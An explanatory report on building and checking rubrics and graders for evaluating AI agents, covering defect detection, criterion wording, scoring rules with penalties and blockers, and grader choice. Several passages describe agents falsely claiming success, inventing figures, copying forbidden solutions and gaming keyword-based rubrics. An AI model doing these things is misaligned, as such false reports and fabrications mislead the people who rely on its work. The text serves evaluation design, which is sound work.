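Aich and colleagues tested whether measurements of a rubric could reveal which defect it had. They took 60 expert-written rubrics, half for professional documents and half for command-line tasks, and had a language model or a simple program damage them in known ways. They made eight variants of each rubric, one for each defect other than weighting, with half of the criteria affected. For 15 of the tasks, they also made lighter and heavier versions of each variant, for a total of 720 variants. They tested weighting separately because a weighting defect leaves the rubric's text unchanged.

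They then measured 17 properties of each rubric. Some were simple, such as the number of criteria. Others relied on a language model playing a panel of experts, who judged how essential each criterion was to the task and how closely it matched the task's objectives. A statistical classifier using these measurements identified the right defect in 75.0% of the 480 variants with half of their criteria damaged, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It mostly confused subjective criteria with ungrounded ones, and misaligned criteria with rigid ones. Treating each pair as a single defect raised its accuracy to 89.4%. Misaligned and rigid criteria are hard to separate even by definition, and RIFT's annotation rules put them under one label.

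An LLM judge that read the task and the rubric and named the defect directly was right 56.7% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier, though, because its inputs were the differences between each damaged rubric and the clean original. The judge saw each rubric without the original and also had to consider that the rubric might be fine. Someone reviewing a new rubric is in the judge's position. The classifier's method would suit a team that wants to know whether an edit damaged an existing rubric.

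The judge missed all 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria, probably because such criteria read well. It also called too many rubrics misaligned, and was right about only a third of them. It recognized just 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, though some of its complaints may have been fair, since the experiment assumed that the experts' originals had no defects. Still, an author who followed all of the judge's advice would spend a lot of time repairing criteria that worked. A better way to find ungrounded criteria is to ask somebody who doesn't know the answers to grade a real submission with the rubric.

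One result shows how a quality score for rubrics can mislead. Merging criteria made the rubrics look more relevant to their tasks, and the more criteria Aich and colleagues merged, the more the score rose. The measure is an average over criteria:

$$\text{weighted relevance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j} W_j R_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the number of criteria, $W_j$ is the importance of objective $j$ (all the importances add up to 1), and $R_{ij}$ is how relevant the panel considers criterion $i$ to objective $j$, from 0 to 1.

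Suppose the sales report has two equally important objectives, correct figures and a supported explanation, and the rubric has one criterion for each. If each criterion is fully relevant to its own objective and irrelevant to the other, both criteria score 0.5, and so does the rubric. Merging them into "the figures are correct and the explanation is supported" creates a single criterion that is fully relevant to both objectives, which doubles the rubric's score to 1.

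Merging the criteria has made the grading worse. A report with correct figures and an unsupported explanation used to earn half the points, but now a strict grader gives it none and a lenient one may give it all of them. The developer also can't tell from a failed verdict which part went wrong. Aich and colleagues warn that any program rewarded for raising average relevance will drift towards merged criteria, and they recommend always reporting the number of criteria next to the average.

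### Rewording criteria against labelled runs

Rubric authors can test a change of wording on runs that people have already labelled. Shi and colleagues did this for the criteria they used to explain why agents failed. Each criterion has a short description, a step-by-step decision procedure, and a list of exclusions that send the grader to a better-fitting criterion. For a bug in the agent's code, the grader must quote the faulty line or a test result that pinpoints the error, and can't infer a bug just because the run failed.

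Two three-person panels separately applied 18 draft criteria to 182 failed runs (the paper's main text gives two people and 200 runs). Pooled across all the criteria, kappa between the panels was 0.66. Shi and colleagues dropped the six criteria with a kappa below 0.5. One panel used "calculation mismatch" as a catch-all for wrong numbers and never used three other criteria. One of those three, "premature termination", describes an agent that announces its next action and then stops. Another criterion, "plan over implementation", describes almost the same thing, so annotators had little reason to use both.

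They then reworded the remaining 12 criteria over 14 rounds, comparing the verdicts of an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the human labels after each change. A failure counted as present if anyone on either panel had marked it. The final wording gave these results:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Human panels with each other, all 18 draft criteria | 0.66 |
| Judge with human labels, all 12 remaining criteria | 0.51 |
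| Human panels with each other, the judge's six best criteria | 0.71 (average) |
| Judge with human labels, the same six criteria | 0.61 (average) |

The judge did best on wrong factual answers, bugs, hidden-test failures, missing deliverables, blocked environments and syntax errors. Most of these leave a definite sign, such as an error message or an absent file. The judge did worse on criteria such as "unverified claim", which covers agents that declare success without checking their work. It reported that failure about a tenth as often as it should have. This may be partly because the published definition requires the judge to rule out a long list of other failures first. "Wrong target", for changes made in the wrong part of a program, appeared only twice in the labelled runs, too few for a meaningful kappa.

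These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Shi and colleagues tuned the wording on the same 182 runs they used to measure agreement, so part of the improvement may come from fitting those runs. Setting some labelled runs aside until the wording is final would avoid this.

Shi and colleagues tested two definitions of a criterion for agents that ran out of time. With the original definition, about 200 tokens long, the judge reached a kappa of 0.48. The longer version included an instruction to put timeouts ahead of failures in the content of the work. Kappa fell to 0.0 because the judge never chose the criterion. Raw agreement could still have looked high, because "no" is the right answer for every run that didn't time out.

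Shi and colleagues suspect that emphatic instructions to choose a label even when another seems to fit confuse this judge. The result covers only one criterion and one model, so it doesn't prove that short instructions are better in general. It does show that an edit that reads like a clarification can make a criterion useless, and that the criterion's writer may only find out by testing it.

They also learned to edit one criterion at a time. Stricter exclusions for "false success claim" moved doubtful runs from that category to "unverified claim". If they had changed both definitions at once, they would have struggled to tell which edit caused the shift.

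Revising a rubric only where graders disagree avoids the cost of labelled runs, but it may not bring the graders closer to human experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach with five LLM judges on news summaries, medical conversations and chat. For each rubric, a model rewrote the parts on which the judges disagreed most, without seeing any human labels. On the summaries, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles more than two graders. Rewriting other parts in the same way produced little of that gain, so disagreement helped locate wording that confused the judges. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

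Rewriting the criteria settled how graders read the disputed parts, but not necessarily in the way the experts read them. Disagreement between graders is an easy way to find the criteria that need attention, but the author still needs human verdicts to know which reading is right.

### Trials before use

Some defects show up only when somebody grades real work with the rubric. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, illustrate this with a request to add a Total column to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. A sensible rubric has three criteria:

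1. The sheet has a column labelled Total.
2. Each total equals the sum of its row.
3. No other sheet has changed.

Suppose three agents attempt the task. The first enters a formula in each row. The second pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which will be wrong as soon as somebody edits the data. Both get full marks under the rubric. The third enters formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet, and graders may disagree about whether that counts as a change. The rubric needs a criterion that separates formulas from fixed numbers and a rule for whether restyling counts as a change, but neither gap is obvious until the attempts are compared.

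If the agent returns the workbook untouched, it still meets the third criterion and, with equal weights, scores one point out of three. Any criterion that forbids something has this problem; for example, a report with no text meets a criterion that forbids false statements. The rubric's author can add a rule that such criteria earn points only if the agent delivered the work, or turn them into penalties so that avoiding a fault earns nothing.

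A rubric test benefits from at least two good submissions that solve the task in different ways, because a rigid criterion will fail one of them. A useful bad submission has the right headings, length and keywords but the wrong content. If it scores well, the rubric is hackable. Clearly good and clearly bad submissions are useful mainly for checking the grader. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim gave each judge five of each per dataset. They required that no bad item beat the good one it was paired with, that at most one pair tie, and that the good items score higher on average.

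Real attempts by several different agents can expose defects in a rubric that its author wouldn't think to test for. Hasanbeig and colleagues had a program repair rubrics for 259 spreadsheet tasks, once using attempts by a single model and once using attempts by models from three families. The program changed 30 rubrics in the first case and 29 in the second, but only nine rubrics were changed in both. AI reviewers then examined 19 of the rubrics that were repaired only when the program used the varied attempts. They judged 11 of the repairs to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. On 11 of the 19 tasks, the benchmark's reference solution was wrong.

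Some repairs harmed the rubric by making it accept a mistake that all three models had made. Agreement among agents is therefore a reason to recheck a criterion against the task, but not enough to relax it. A criterion that every attempt meets doesn't distinguish between these agents, but it may still belong on the rubric. For example, a rule against deleting customer data should stay even if no agent has broken it yet.

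Wang and colleagues make trials a condition of using a rubric at all. Each of their rubrics must pass three checks:

| Check | Requirement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every explicit requirement in the task has at least one criterion | Requirements that the task leaves unstated |
| Discrimination | The rubric separates a professional's document from deliberately degraded or clearly weaker versions | Smaller differences between good documents |
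| Agreement | Two graders reach a kappa of at least 0.75, and the author revises or removes criteria on which they disagree | Mistakes that both graders make |

The discrimination check is easier to pass than it sounds. Wang and colleagues derive each task's rubric partly from the professional's own document, which they acknowledge nearly guarantees that document a win. For a fairer comparison, they used rubrics derived from other documents of the same type. The professionals' work then averaged 73.7 points out of 100, and three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. With 20 tasks, the confidence intervals overlapped. A rubric that easily rejects degraded work may still be unable to rank competent work.

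Four LLM judges from different companies reached an average kappa of 0.76 across the 20 tasks, just above the threshold. No financial professionals graded the documents, so the figure doesn't show that a practising analyst would give the same verdicts. Removing disputed criteria also needs care, because the qualities that are hardest to agree on may be among the most important. Rewriting such a criterion with a clearer rule or a better example is usually worth trying first.

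The trial submissions remain useful once the rubric is in use. Hasanbeig and colleagues recommend regrading the same saved submissions after every repair to the rubric, so that differences in the work can't affect the comparison. Grading each submission several times before an edit shows how much the scores vary when the rubric stays the same, which makes it easier to tell whether the edit changed anything.

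## Turning verdicts into a score

Graders give a run a verdict on every criterion, and a scoring rule combines each run's verdicts into one number. A different rule can change which run scores highest, even when the graders agree on every verdict.

### One expense sheet, five scoring rules

In an invented example, an agent has to prepare a spreadsheet of a company's quarterly expenses and email it to the finance director. In run A, the formulas skip a row, so the totals are wrong, but everything else is right. In run B, the agent does everything the task requires but adds a comparison with last year's spending, using a figure it made up for last year.

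| Criterion | Points | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals are correct | 5 | No | Yes |
| Sheet includes all departments | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Totals are live formulas | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Email went to the right person | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Columns have labels | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty: sheet contains an invented figure | −6 | No | Yes |

In the formulas below, $M$ is the number of criteria, $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the run meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A penalty is a criterion with a negative weight, which a run "meets" by containing the fault.

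The simplest rule is the share of criteria met:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i m_i$$

This rule doesn't allow penalties, so the author has to reword the penalty as a sixth ordinary criterion, "the sheet contains no invented figure". Each run then fails one of the six criteria and scores 5/6.

A weighted share makes some criteria count for more than others:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin et al., 2026) uses this rule to grade agents' reports on 203 research tasks from everyday life and work. Each criterion has a weight of up to 1, in steps of 0.1. Every task counts equally in the average, however many criteria it has. In the expense example, if the reworded criterion is worth six points, the maximum is 21. Run A then scores 16/21 and run B 15/21.

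Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, keep penalties separate. Their benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, with weights from −5 to 5. They subtract the penalties from the points earned and divide by the positive weights only:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Run A earns 10 of the 15 available points. Run B earns all 15 and loses six, so it scores 9/15.

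An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 to a run that meets every criterion and 0 to any other run, with penalties again reworded as ordinary criteria:

$$\prod_i m_i$$

METR applied this rule to its five failure modes. Both expense sheets score 0.

The last rule combines blockers with weights. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how Cognition's coding benchmark uses it. A code change that fails any blocker scores 0, and a change that clears them all gets a weighted score for everything it did right. If $B$ is the set of blockers, the score is

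$$\left(\prod_{i\in B} m_i\right)\times(\text{weighted share})$$

This table applies each rule to the two expense sheets. The rows with blockers use the weighted share with penalties.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 5/6 (83%) | 5/6 (83%) | Tie |
| Weighted share, penalty reworded | 16/21 (76%) | 15/21 (71%) | A |
| Weighted share with penalties | 10/15 (67%) | 9/15 (60%) | A |
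| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Correct totals as a blocker | 0 | 9/15 (60%) | B |
| No invented figures as a blocker | 10/15 (67%) | 0 | A |

Weights set how much each failure counts relative to the others. Without blockers, run A leads only because the penalty for an invented figure (six points) is larger than the value of correct totals (five). If the penalty were four points, run B would lead. A team that hasn't decided which of these faults is worse can't say which run is better, and using a formula only hides the fact that somebody chose the weights.

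Rewording a penalty as an ordinary criterion never changes the order of two runs on the same task, because it adds the same six points to both and divides by a larger total. But it raises the score of an agent that delivers nothing from 0/15 to 6/21 (29%), since an empty sheet contains no invented figures. It also shrinks the gap between runs A and B from 6.7 percentage points to 4.8. The gap shrinks more on tasks with heavier penalties, so the two versions can rank agents differently when a benchmark averages many tasks.

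Penalties can also push a score below zero. A sheet that gets everything wrong and includes an invented figure scores −6/15, or −40%, which is lower than the score for delivering nothing. That may be the right result if somebody could act on the invented figure. If a team raises negative scores to zero, it can no longer tell useless work from harmful work by score, but a terrible run no longer cancels out part of a good one in the average.

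### Weights in a tree

Weighting criteria against each other becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, as in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Agents in this benchmark try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and the rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria, an average of about 416 per paper. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with an author of the paper being reproduced, which took several weeks.

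They arranged each rubric as a tree. The top represents the whole task, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. Below it are the separate contributions, and below those are increasingly specific requirements. They kept dividing until an expert who knew the paper could check a single requirement in less than 15 minutes. Only these smallest requirements, the "leaves", get a verdict. Every other item in the tree gets the weighted average of the items directly below it:

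$$s(v)=\frac{\sum_{c} w_c\, s(c)}{\sum_{c} w_c}$$

Here $c$ runs over the items directly below $v$, and $s$ is 1 or 0 for a leaf. The top item's score is the task's score.

The person setting the weights only has to compare an item with its siblings in the tree. Suppose a paper's main result has a weight of 3 and three leaves, while a side experiment has a weight of 1 and 20 leaves because it involves many settings. The side experiment accounts for a quarter of the score however many leaves it has, whereas in a flat list with equal weights it would account for 20/23 (87%).

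The drawback is that nobody sets a leaf's final weight directly. It is the product of the shares along the path from the top. In this example, a leaf with half of the main result's weight is worth 3/4 × 1/2 = 37.5% of the score, while each leaf of the side experiment is worth 1.25%. The rubric's author should calculate these products before using it and check the largest, since a contribution with only one leaf puts all of its weight on a single verdict.

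### Setting weights and checking them

A weight should reflect how much a requirement matters to the person who needs the work. Starace and colleagues say that their weights represent importance, not necessarily difficulty. Emailing a file is easy for an agent, but sending the company's expenses to the wrong person could be the worst mistake in the example.

One way to test weights is to score real pieces of work with them. The open-source maintainers who write tasks for FrontierCode decide which criteria are blockers, weight the rest and document their reasons. Lu and colleagues then require each maintainer to write four different solutions that should get different scores between 0 and 100%. If a solution the maintainer considers mediocre scores 90%, something in the rubric needs to change. For the expense sheet, the finance director could rank a few sample runs by preference before seeing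 their scores.

A team can also check weights without any sample work by asking a panel which criteria are essential. The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a statistic for this in 1975, the content validity ratio. If $n$ of $N$ experts call a criterion essential, its ratio is

$$\text{CVR}=\frac{n-N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the criterion essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. An invented panel of five might vote on the expense rubric like this:

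| Criterion | Size of weight | "Essential" votes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals are correct | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Email went to the right person | 4 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Sheet includes all departments | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| No invented figure | 6 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Totals are live formulas | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Columns have labels | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |

Aich and colleagues use these ratios in three checks. One is the rank correlation between the weights and the ratios, which is 1 if both put the criteria in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For the expense rubric it is about 0.64, because the panel considers the heaviest criterion less essential than three others. If the rubric's author accidentally swapped the weights for the email and the labels, the correlation would drop to about −0.14.

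They also calculate the share of the total weight in core criteria, which are those with a ratio above zero. The four core criteria in the expense rubric account for 18 of the 21 points, counting the penalty as six.

The remaining check is how much of the score a run keeps if it fails one core criterion and does everything else right. Aich and colleagues take the worst case, which is the core criterion with the smallest weight:

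$$\max_{i\in C}\left(1-\frac{|w_i|}{P+N_p}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of core criteria, $P$ is the sum of the positive weights (15), and $N_p$ is the total size of the penalties (6). The core criterion with the lowest weight is including all departments, so a run can fail it and still keep 18/21, or 86%.

The result depends on how the formula treats penalties. A run that fails only the email criterion scores 17/21 (81%) by this formula, but 11/15 (73%) under the ResearchRubrics rule. Both deduct four points, but this formula divides by 21, the full range from the worst possible result (−6) to the best (15), so the run gets credit for avoiding the invented figure. ResearchRubrics divides by 15, the most that a run can earn, and gives no credit for avoiding a penalty. A team should use its own scoring rule for this check, or it may underestimate how much a core failure lowers the score.

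Aich and colleagues applied the three checks to 60 expert-written rubrics for agent tasks. Twelve had no usable correlation because the panel rated all of their criteria equally essential. Of the other 48, ten had a negative correlation, and the average was only 0.195. Core criteria had about 84% of the weight on average, so most rubrics gave most of their points to the right criteria, even if they didn't rank the criteria as the panel did.

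For each task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played the panel by inventing five expert profiles, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task about emergency heart care, and voting as each of them. The five votes aren't independent because they come from one model, and the rubric writers may have had reasons for their weights that the task instructions don't mention. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to ask the rubric's writer about the weights. Lawshe's ratio also measures only how many experts call a criterion essential, not how bad it would be to fail it. In the expense example, it can't distinguish the totals from the email, although only one of those mistakes is easy to fix.

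On average, a response could fail its lowest-weighted core criterion and keep 95% of the score. Failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria has the same effect. In a long rubric, each failure takes only a small share off the score, even when the weights aren't badly set.

To test the checks on bad weights, Aich and colleagues took 35 rubrics and moved points from core criteria to the rest. At the mildest setting, which aimed to move a quarter of the points, the average correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52. Moving more points barely changed it, because the order had already reversed. The core criteria's share of the weight kept falling, from 72% to 47%, 25% and finally 8%. The correlation is therefore useful for noticing a problem, but the share is better for judging how large it is. Of the 17 measurements they use to find other defects, 16 didn't change, so a rubric can look sound by those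 16 and still have its weights backwards.

None of these checks accounts for blockers. If correct totals are a blocker, a run with incorrect totals gets no credit, whatever score the formula gives.

Another test compares the final scores with people's overall opinions. In *LifeSearch*, Wang and colleagues found that their scores ranked agents much as human readers did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This supports using the scores to compare agents, but it doesn't show that the individual weights are right, since equal weights might have produced the same ranking. The scores for single reports can also be inaccurate even if the averages over many tasks are accurate.

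### Whether unusable work should earn marks

The strongest reason to give partial credit is that it shows progress on tasks that no agent can yet finish. Replicating a paper means matching its results, but Starace and colleagues also gave credit for writing the right code and running it successfully, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. The best agent they tested in April 2025 averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. An all-or-nothing rule would probably have given both the agent and the people zero.

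Strict standards can also leave current models tied. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. That result is useful to an employer but doesn't help anyone choose between the six models.

Partial credit can also make comparisons more precise. Suppose an agent fully completes 20% of tasks. With a sample of 20 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate (how much the rate would vary by chance) is about nine percentage points. If the agent's partial-credit scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is about half as large. All-or-nothing scoring would need four times as many tasks to be equally precise.

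Partial credit may reward work that is of no use. In the expense example, a run that sends a perfect spreadsheet to the wrong person scores 73%, even though the finance director receives nothing and someone else now has the company's accounts. An agent that did this every time would average 73% without ever completing the task. Sharma and colleagues warn that an overall score of 60% could mean dangerous gaps in the core requirements or just a lack of polish. Their own scale doesn't prevent this. Criteria that are mandatory for an adequate answer get a weight of 4 or 5, but a response that fails one loses only those points.

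Early steps can also be a poor guide to the final result, since an agent may write plausible code for every experiment in a paper and still be far from reproducing any of them. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only whether the agent wrote the right code, without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on this version, but scores on it correlated only weakly (0.48) with scores on the full benchmark, even though both include the same code-writing criteria.

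Half marks for a single criterion are a separate question. Sharma and colleagues tested whether it helps to have a "partially satisfied" verdict worth half of a criterion's weight. They graded reports from three commercial research agents both ways:

| Agent | With half marks | Pass/fail only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

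Allowing half marks raised every score by six to eight points and left the agents' ranking unchanged. It also made LLM judges agree less with human experts. Macro F1, an average accuracy score, fell from between 0.72 and 0.76 with pass/fail verdicts to between 0.53 and 0.57 with half marks. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since guesses are right less often with three options than with two. Still, Sharma and colleagues conclude that half marks add ambiguity without separating the agents any better. When part of a criterion deserves credit, splitting the criterion in two is usually better.

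### What blockers solve and what they cost

Blockers address the complaint that unusable work earns marks. If sending the file to the right person is a blocker, the misdirected expense sheet scores 0% instead of 73%. Among usable runs, the weights still score a tidy sheet higher than one with no labels, which an all-or-nothing rule can't do.

Blockers also make an average score easier to interpret. A run that fails a blocker scores 0 and no run can score more than 100%, so an agent's average can't be higher than the share of its runs that cleared every blocker. An average of 45% therefore means that at least 45% of the runs were acceptable. Without blockers, an agent that never produced acceptable work could get the same average.

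A score with blockers doesn't show an agent's progress until it clears every blocker. An agent that used to fail five blockers and now fails one still scores 0. On a benchmark such as PaperBench, where nearly every attempt falls short of a full replication, this would remove most of the information. A team can still show this progress by publishing the share of runs that clear every blocker, the score with blockers, and the weighted share with blockers ignored. Lu and colleagues publish the first two.

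FrontierCode shows how much power a blocker gives its author. In one task, the agent must add a warning-printing function to an open-source C++ project and use it for every warning. The maintainer wants all of a multi-line warning to go through the function, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for only the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. The output is identical for now, but if a developer later changed where the function sends its messages, the first line of a warning would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the agent's change scores 0.

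That is a reasonable decision for a maintainer who will have to keep working with the code. A user who only needs the program to work might take off a few points or none. How much to deduct depends on whose standard the score is supposed to represent, so weights and formulas can't settle it. FrontierCode states that its standard is what the maintainer would merge.

A mistaken blocker also does much more harm than a mistaken weight. Before a FrontierCode task is ready, its author checks for mistaken blockers with a correct solution that takes a different approach from the reference. The author also writes a deliberately wrong solution designed to pass.

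Blockers also make grading errors do more damage to scores. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a run has met. With ordinary weights, a flawless run loses an average of 2% of its score. With ten blockers and independent errors, about 18% of flawless runs score 0. Blockers should therefore be requirements that a grader can check with near certainty, or at least be checked again before a run scores 0.

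Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses the same scoring rule on harder tasks. The table compares its results with those from the previous version, 1.1.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
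| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest of the eight models grew from about 11 percentage points to 28. The new tasks have 43% more blockers, which would lower scores even if the agents' work stayed the same. For example, an agent with an independent 95% chance of clearing each blocker would clear all of them 60% of the time if there were ten and 49% if there were 14. But Cognition also drew the tasks from more projects and made them larger. The reference solutions change 67% more files on average, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the difference comes from the blockers.

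Each FrontierCode score also depends on choices outside the rubric. For the first version, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times per task at every available level of reasoning effort, averaged the five runs, and reported the highest average. This slightly favours models that offer more levels, because each level is another chance to get a lucky result. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the benchmark, states that a run also scores 0 if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution. Starace and colleagues likewise gave a 0 to ten of their 646 runs, in which agents had used forbidden material such as the paper authors' own code. Such a rule acts as a blocker for the trace, however good the outcome looks.

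### When one mistake costs points several times

One mistake can make a run fail two criteria, even if they measure different things. Suppose a third expense sheet leaves out the marketing department but has no other mistakes. It fails the criterion on including all departments, and because its company-wide totals are wrong, it also fails the criterion on correct totals. The run loses eight points for one omission and scores 7/15. If correct totals are a blocker, it scores 0.

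The double deduction is fair if the finance director will copy the grand total into a report, because the omission has then done two kinds of damage. If the criterion on totals is supposed to test whether the agent can add up, the run should pass it. The criterion's author can reword it as "each total equals the sum of the rows in the sheet", which raises the score to 12/15.

Another option is to mark the totals criterion "not applicable" when a department is missing and remove its five points from both the numerator and the denominator. The run then scores 7/10, or 70%. Run A, which included every department and only got the totals wrong, scores lower, at 67%. Removing criteria can reward an agent for failing earlier, so it works best for requirements that never applied to the task.

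Penalties create the same problem less obviously. A strict grader might decide that run A's wrong totals are "invented" because they appear nowhere in the company's records. The run would then lose five points for the totals and another six for inventing a figure, and its score would fall from 10/15 to 4/15. The rubric can prevent this by stating that arithmetic errors don't count as invented figures.

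In PaperBench, one mistake can affect hundreds of criteria. Each submission must include a script that runs all of its code, and a submission without one fails every criterion on running the code and matching the results. An agent could implement every method in the paper correctly but leave out the script, and it would keep only the points for writing code. The rule is reasonable because PaperBench counts a result as replicated only if it appears when the submission is run on a fresh machine. But the score alone doesn't distinguish this agent from one whose experiments all ran and produced the wrong results. The developer can tell them apart from the separate scores for writing code, running it and matching results.

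A rubric author can look for these overlaps before grading starts by adding one mistake to a perfect submission and counting how many verdicts change. If several do, the author can add up the points lost and compare the total with the intended deduction for that mistake.

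## Choosing and setting up the grader

Choosing a grader for any criterion starts with working out where the evidence is and which graders have access to it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, distinguishes what an agent reports from the actual result, using the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader that reads only the agent's message will mark the booking as done. A program that queries the database won't make that mistake, but it can't judge whether the agent explained the fare rules clearly.

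### What each grader can see

The table compares four kinds of grader. An agentic judge is an LLM judge that can open files and run tools before it gives a verdict.

| Grader | What it can see | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | The files, databases and logs that its author told it to query | Work to write, almost nothing to run | Rejects correct work in an unexpected form, or accepts bad work that satisfies the check |
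| Person | Anything, including how a slide looks | The highest per verdict, especially for experts | Tiredness, gaps in expertise, a private reading of the criterion |
| LLM judge reading the trace | What the agent wrote, what it did and what its tools returned | Rises with the length of the trace and the number of times the judge reads it | Misses how the finished file turned out |
| Agentic judge | The finished files in their original format and the state of the system | Usually well under a few dollars per run | Opens the wrong file, or loses track of a value that passes through several files |

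Program checks can be badly wrong, even though they look objective. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results, partly because the grading program rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed this and other faults in the tasks and ran the agent with less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%.

To assign a criterion, go down this list and stop at the first grader that fits:

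1. Use a program if it can check the criterion and will accept every correct form of the work.
2. Use an LLM judge that reads the trace if the trace contains all the evidence. This suits criteria about conduct, such as whether the agent asked permission before deleting a file.
3. Use an agentic judge if the grader has to inspect finished files or the state of a system.
4. Use a person if the LLM judge didn't match experts on that criterion in a trial, or if the score matters and nobody has run a trial.

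For the expense sheet in the previous section, a program can look up the email's recipient in the mail log. It can also check the totals and formulas if the task fixes the layout. If agents can choose the layout, an agentic judge has to find the right cells first. An agentic judge is also the best choice for tracing a suspicious figure back to the company's records. If the rubric required judging whether the sheet would help the finance director decide where to cut spending, someone who works in finance should grade at least the first batch. A person should also confirm any failed blocker.

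Anthropic has a similar order of preference and uses people mainly to validate the other graders. It also warns against requiring specific steps in a set order, since agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. Criteria about the trace work best when the agent's conduct itself matters, such as when it copies a published solution.

### Four graders on investment-banking work

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests graders on 24 tasks from BankerToolBench, a benchmark whose tasks, such as building a merger model, take a junior investment banker about five hours. Each task's rubric has 67 to 128 criteria, for a total of 2,464. Each task has one agent run, by either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5.

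Two practising investment bankers separately judged every criterion in the original files. They agreed on 92.1% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82. A senior reviewer then settled the disagreements and corrected other verdicts where necessary. Dücker and colleagues released the result as BankerVerifierBench and used it to compare four graders:

- AutoRubric reads the full trace and makes a separate call to the model for each criterion. It never opens the finished files. It comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*.
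- Archipelago compares the files before and after the run, converts the changed documents to text and makes a separate call for each criterion.
- Agent-as-a-Judge opens files itself, but follows a sequence of steps that its designers fixed in advance.
- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is an agent with a terminal and a file editor. It works in the same software environment as the graded agent and decides for each criterion what to open and what to check.

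According to the final human labels, the runs met 66.3% of the criteria. A grader that always answered "met" would therefore be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. To avoid rewarding this, Dücker and colleagues scored the graders on the unmet criteria:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ (precision) is the share of the grader's "unmet" verdicts that match the human labels, and $R$ (recall) is the share of the criteria labeled unmet that the grader also marks unmet. On an average pass through the 24 tasks, Gandalf marked about 828 criteria as unmet, and 716 of those verdicts matched the human labels, so $P$ is 0.866. The labels contain 831 unmet criteria, so $R$ is 0.862 and F1 is 0.864. F1 would be 0 for a grader that always answered "met" and 0.504 for one that always answered "unmet".

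Dücker and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenClaw, a private set of 24 personal tasks with 396 criteria. The tasks include managing a calendar and contacting people. All four graders in this table used Gemini 3 Flash. The costs are for grading all 24 tasks once.

| Grader | Wrong verdicts, banking | Cost, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | Cost, personal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
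| Gandalf | 9.2% | $9.81 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 10.3% | $46.73 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 11.1% | $80.92 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 18.5% | $53.25 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

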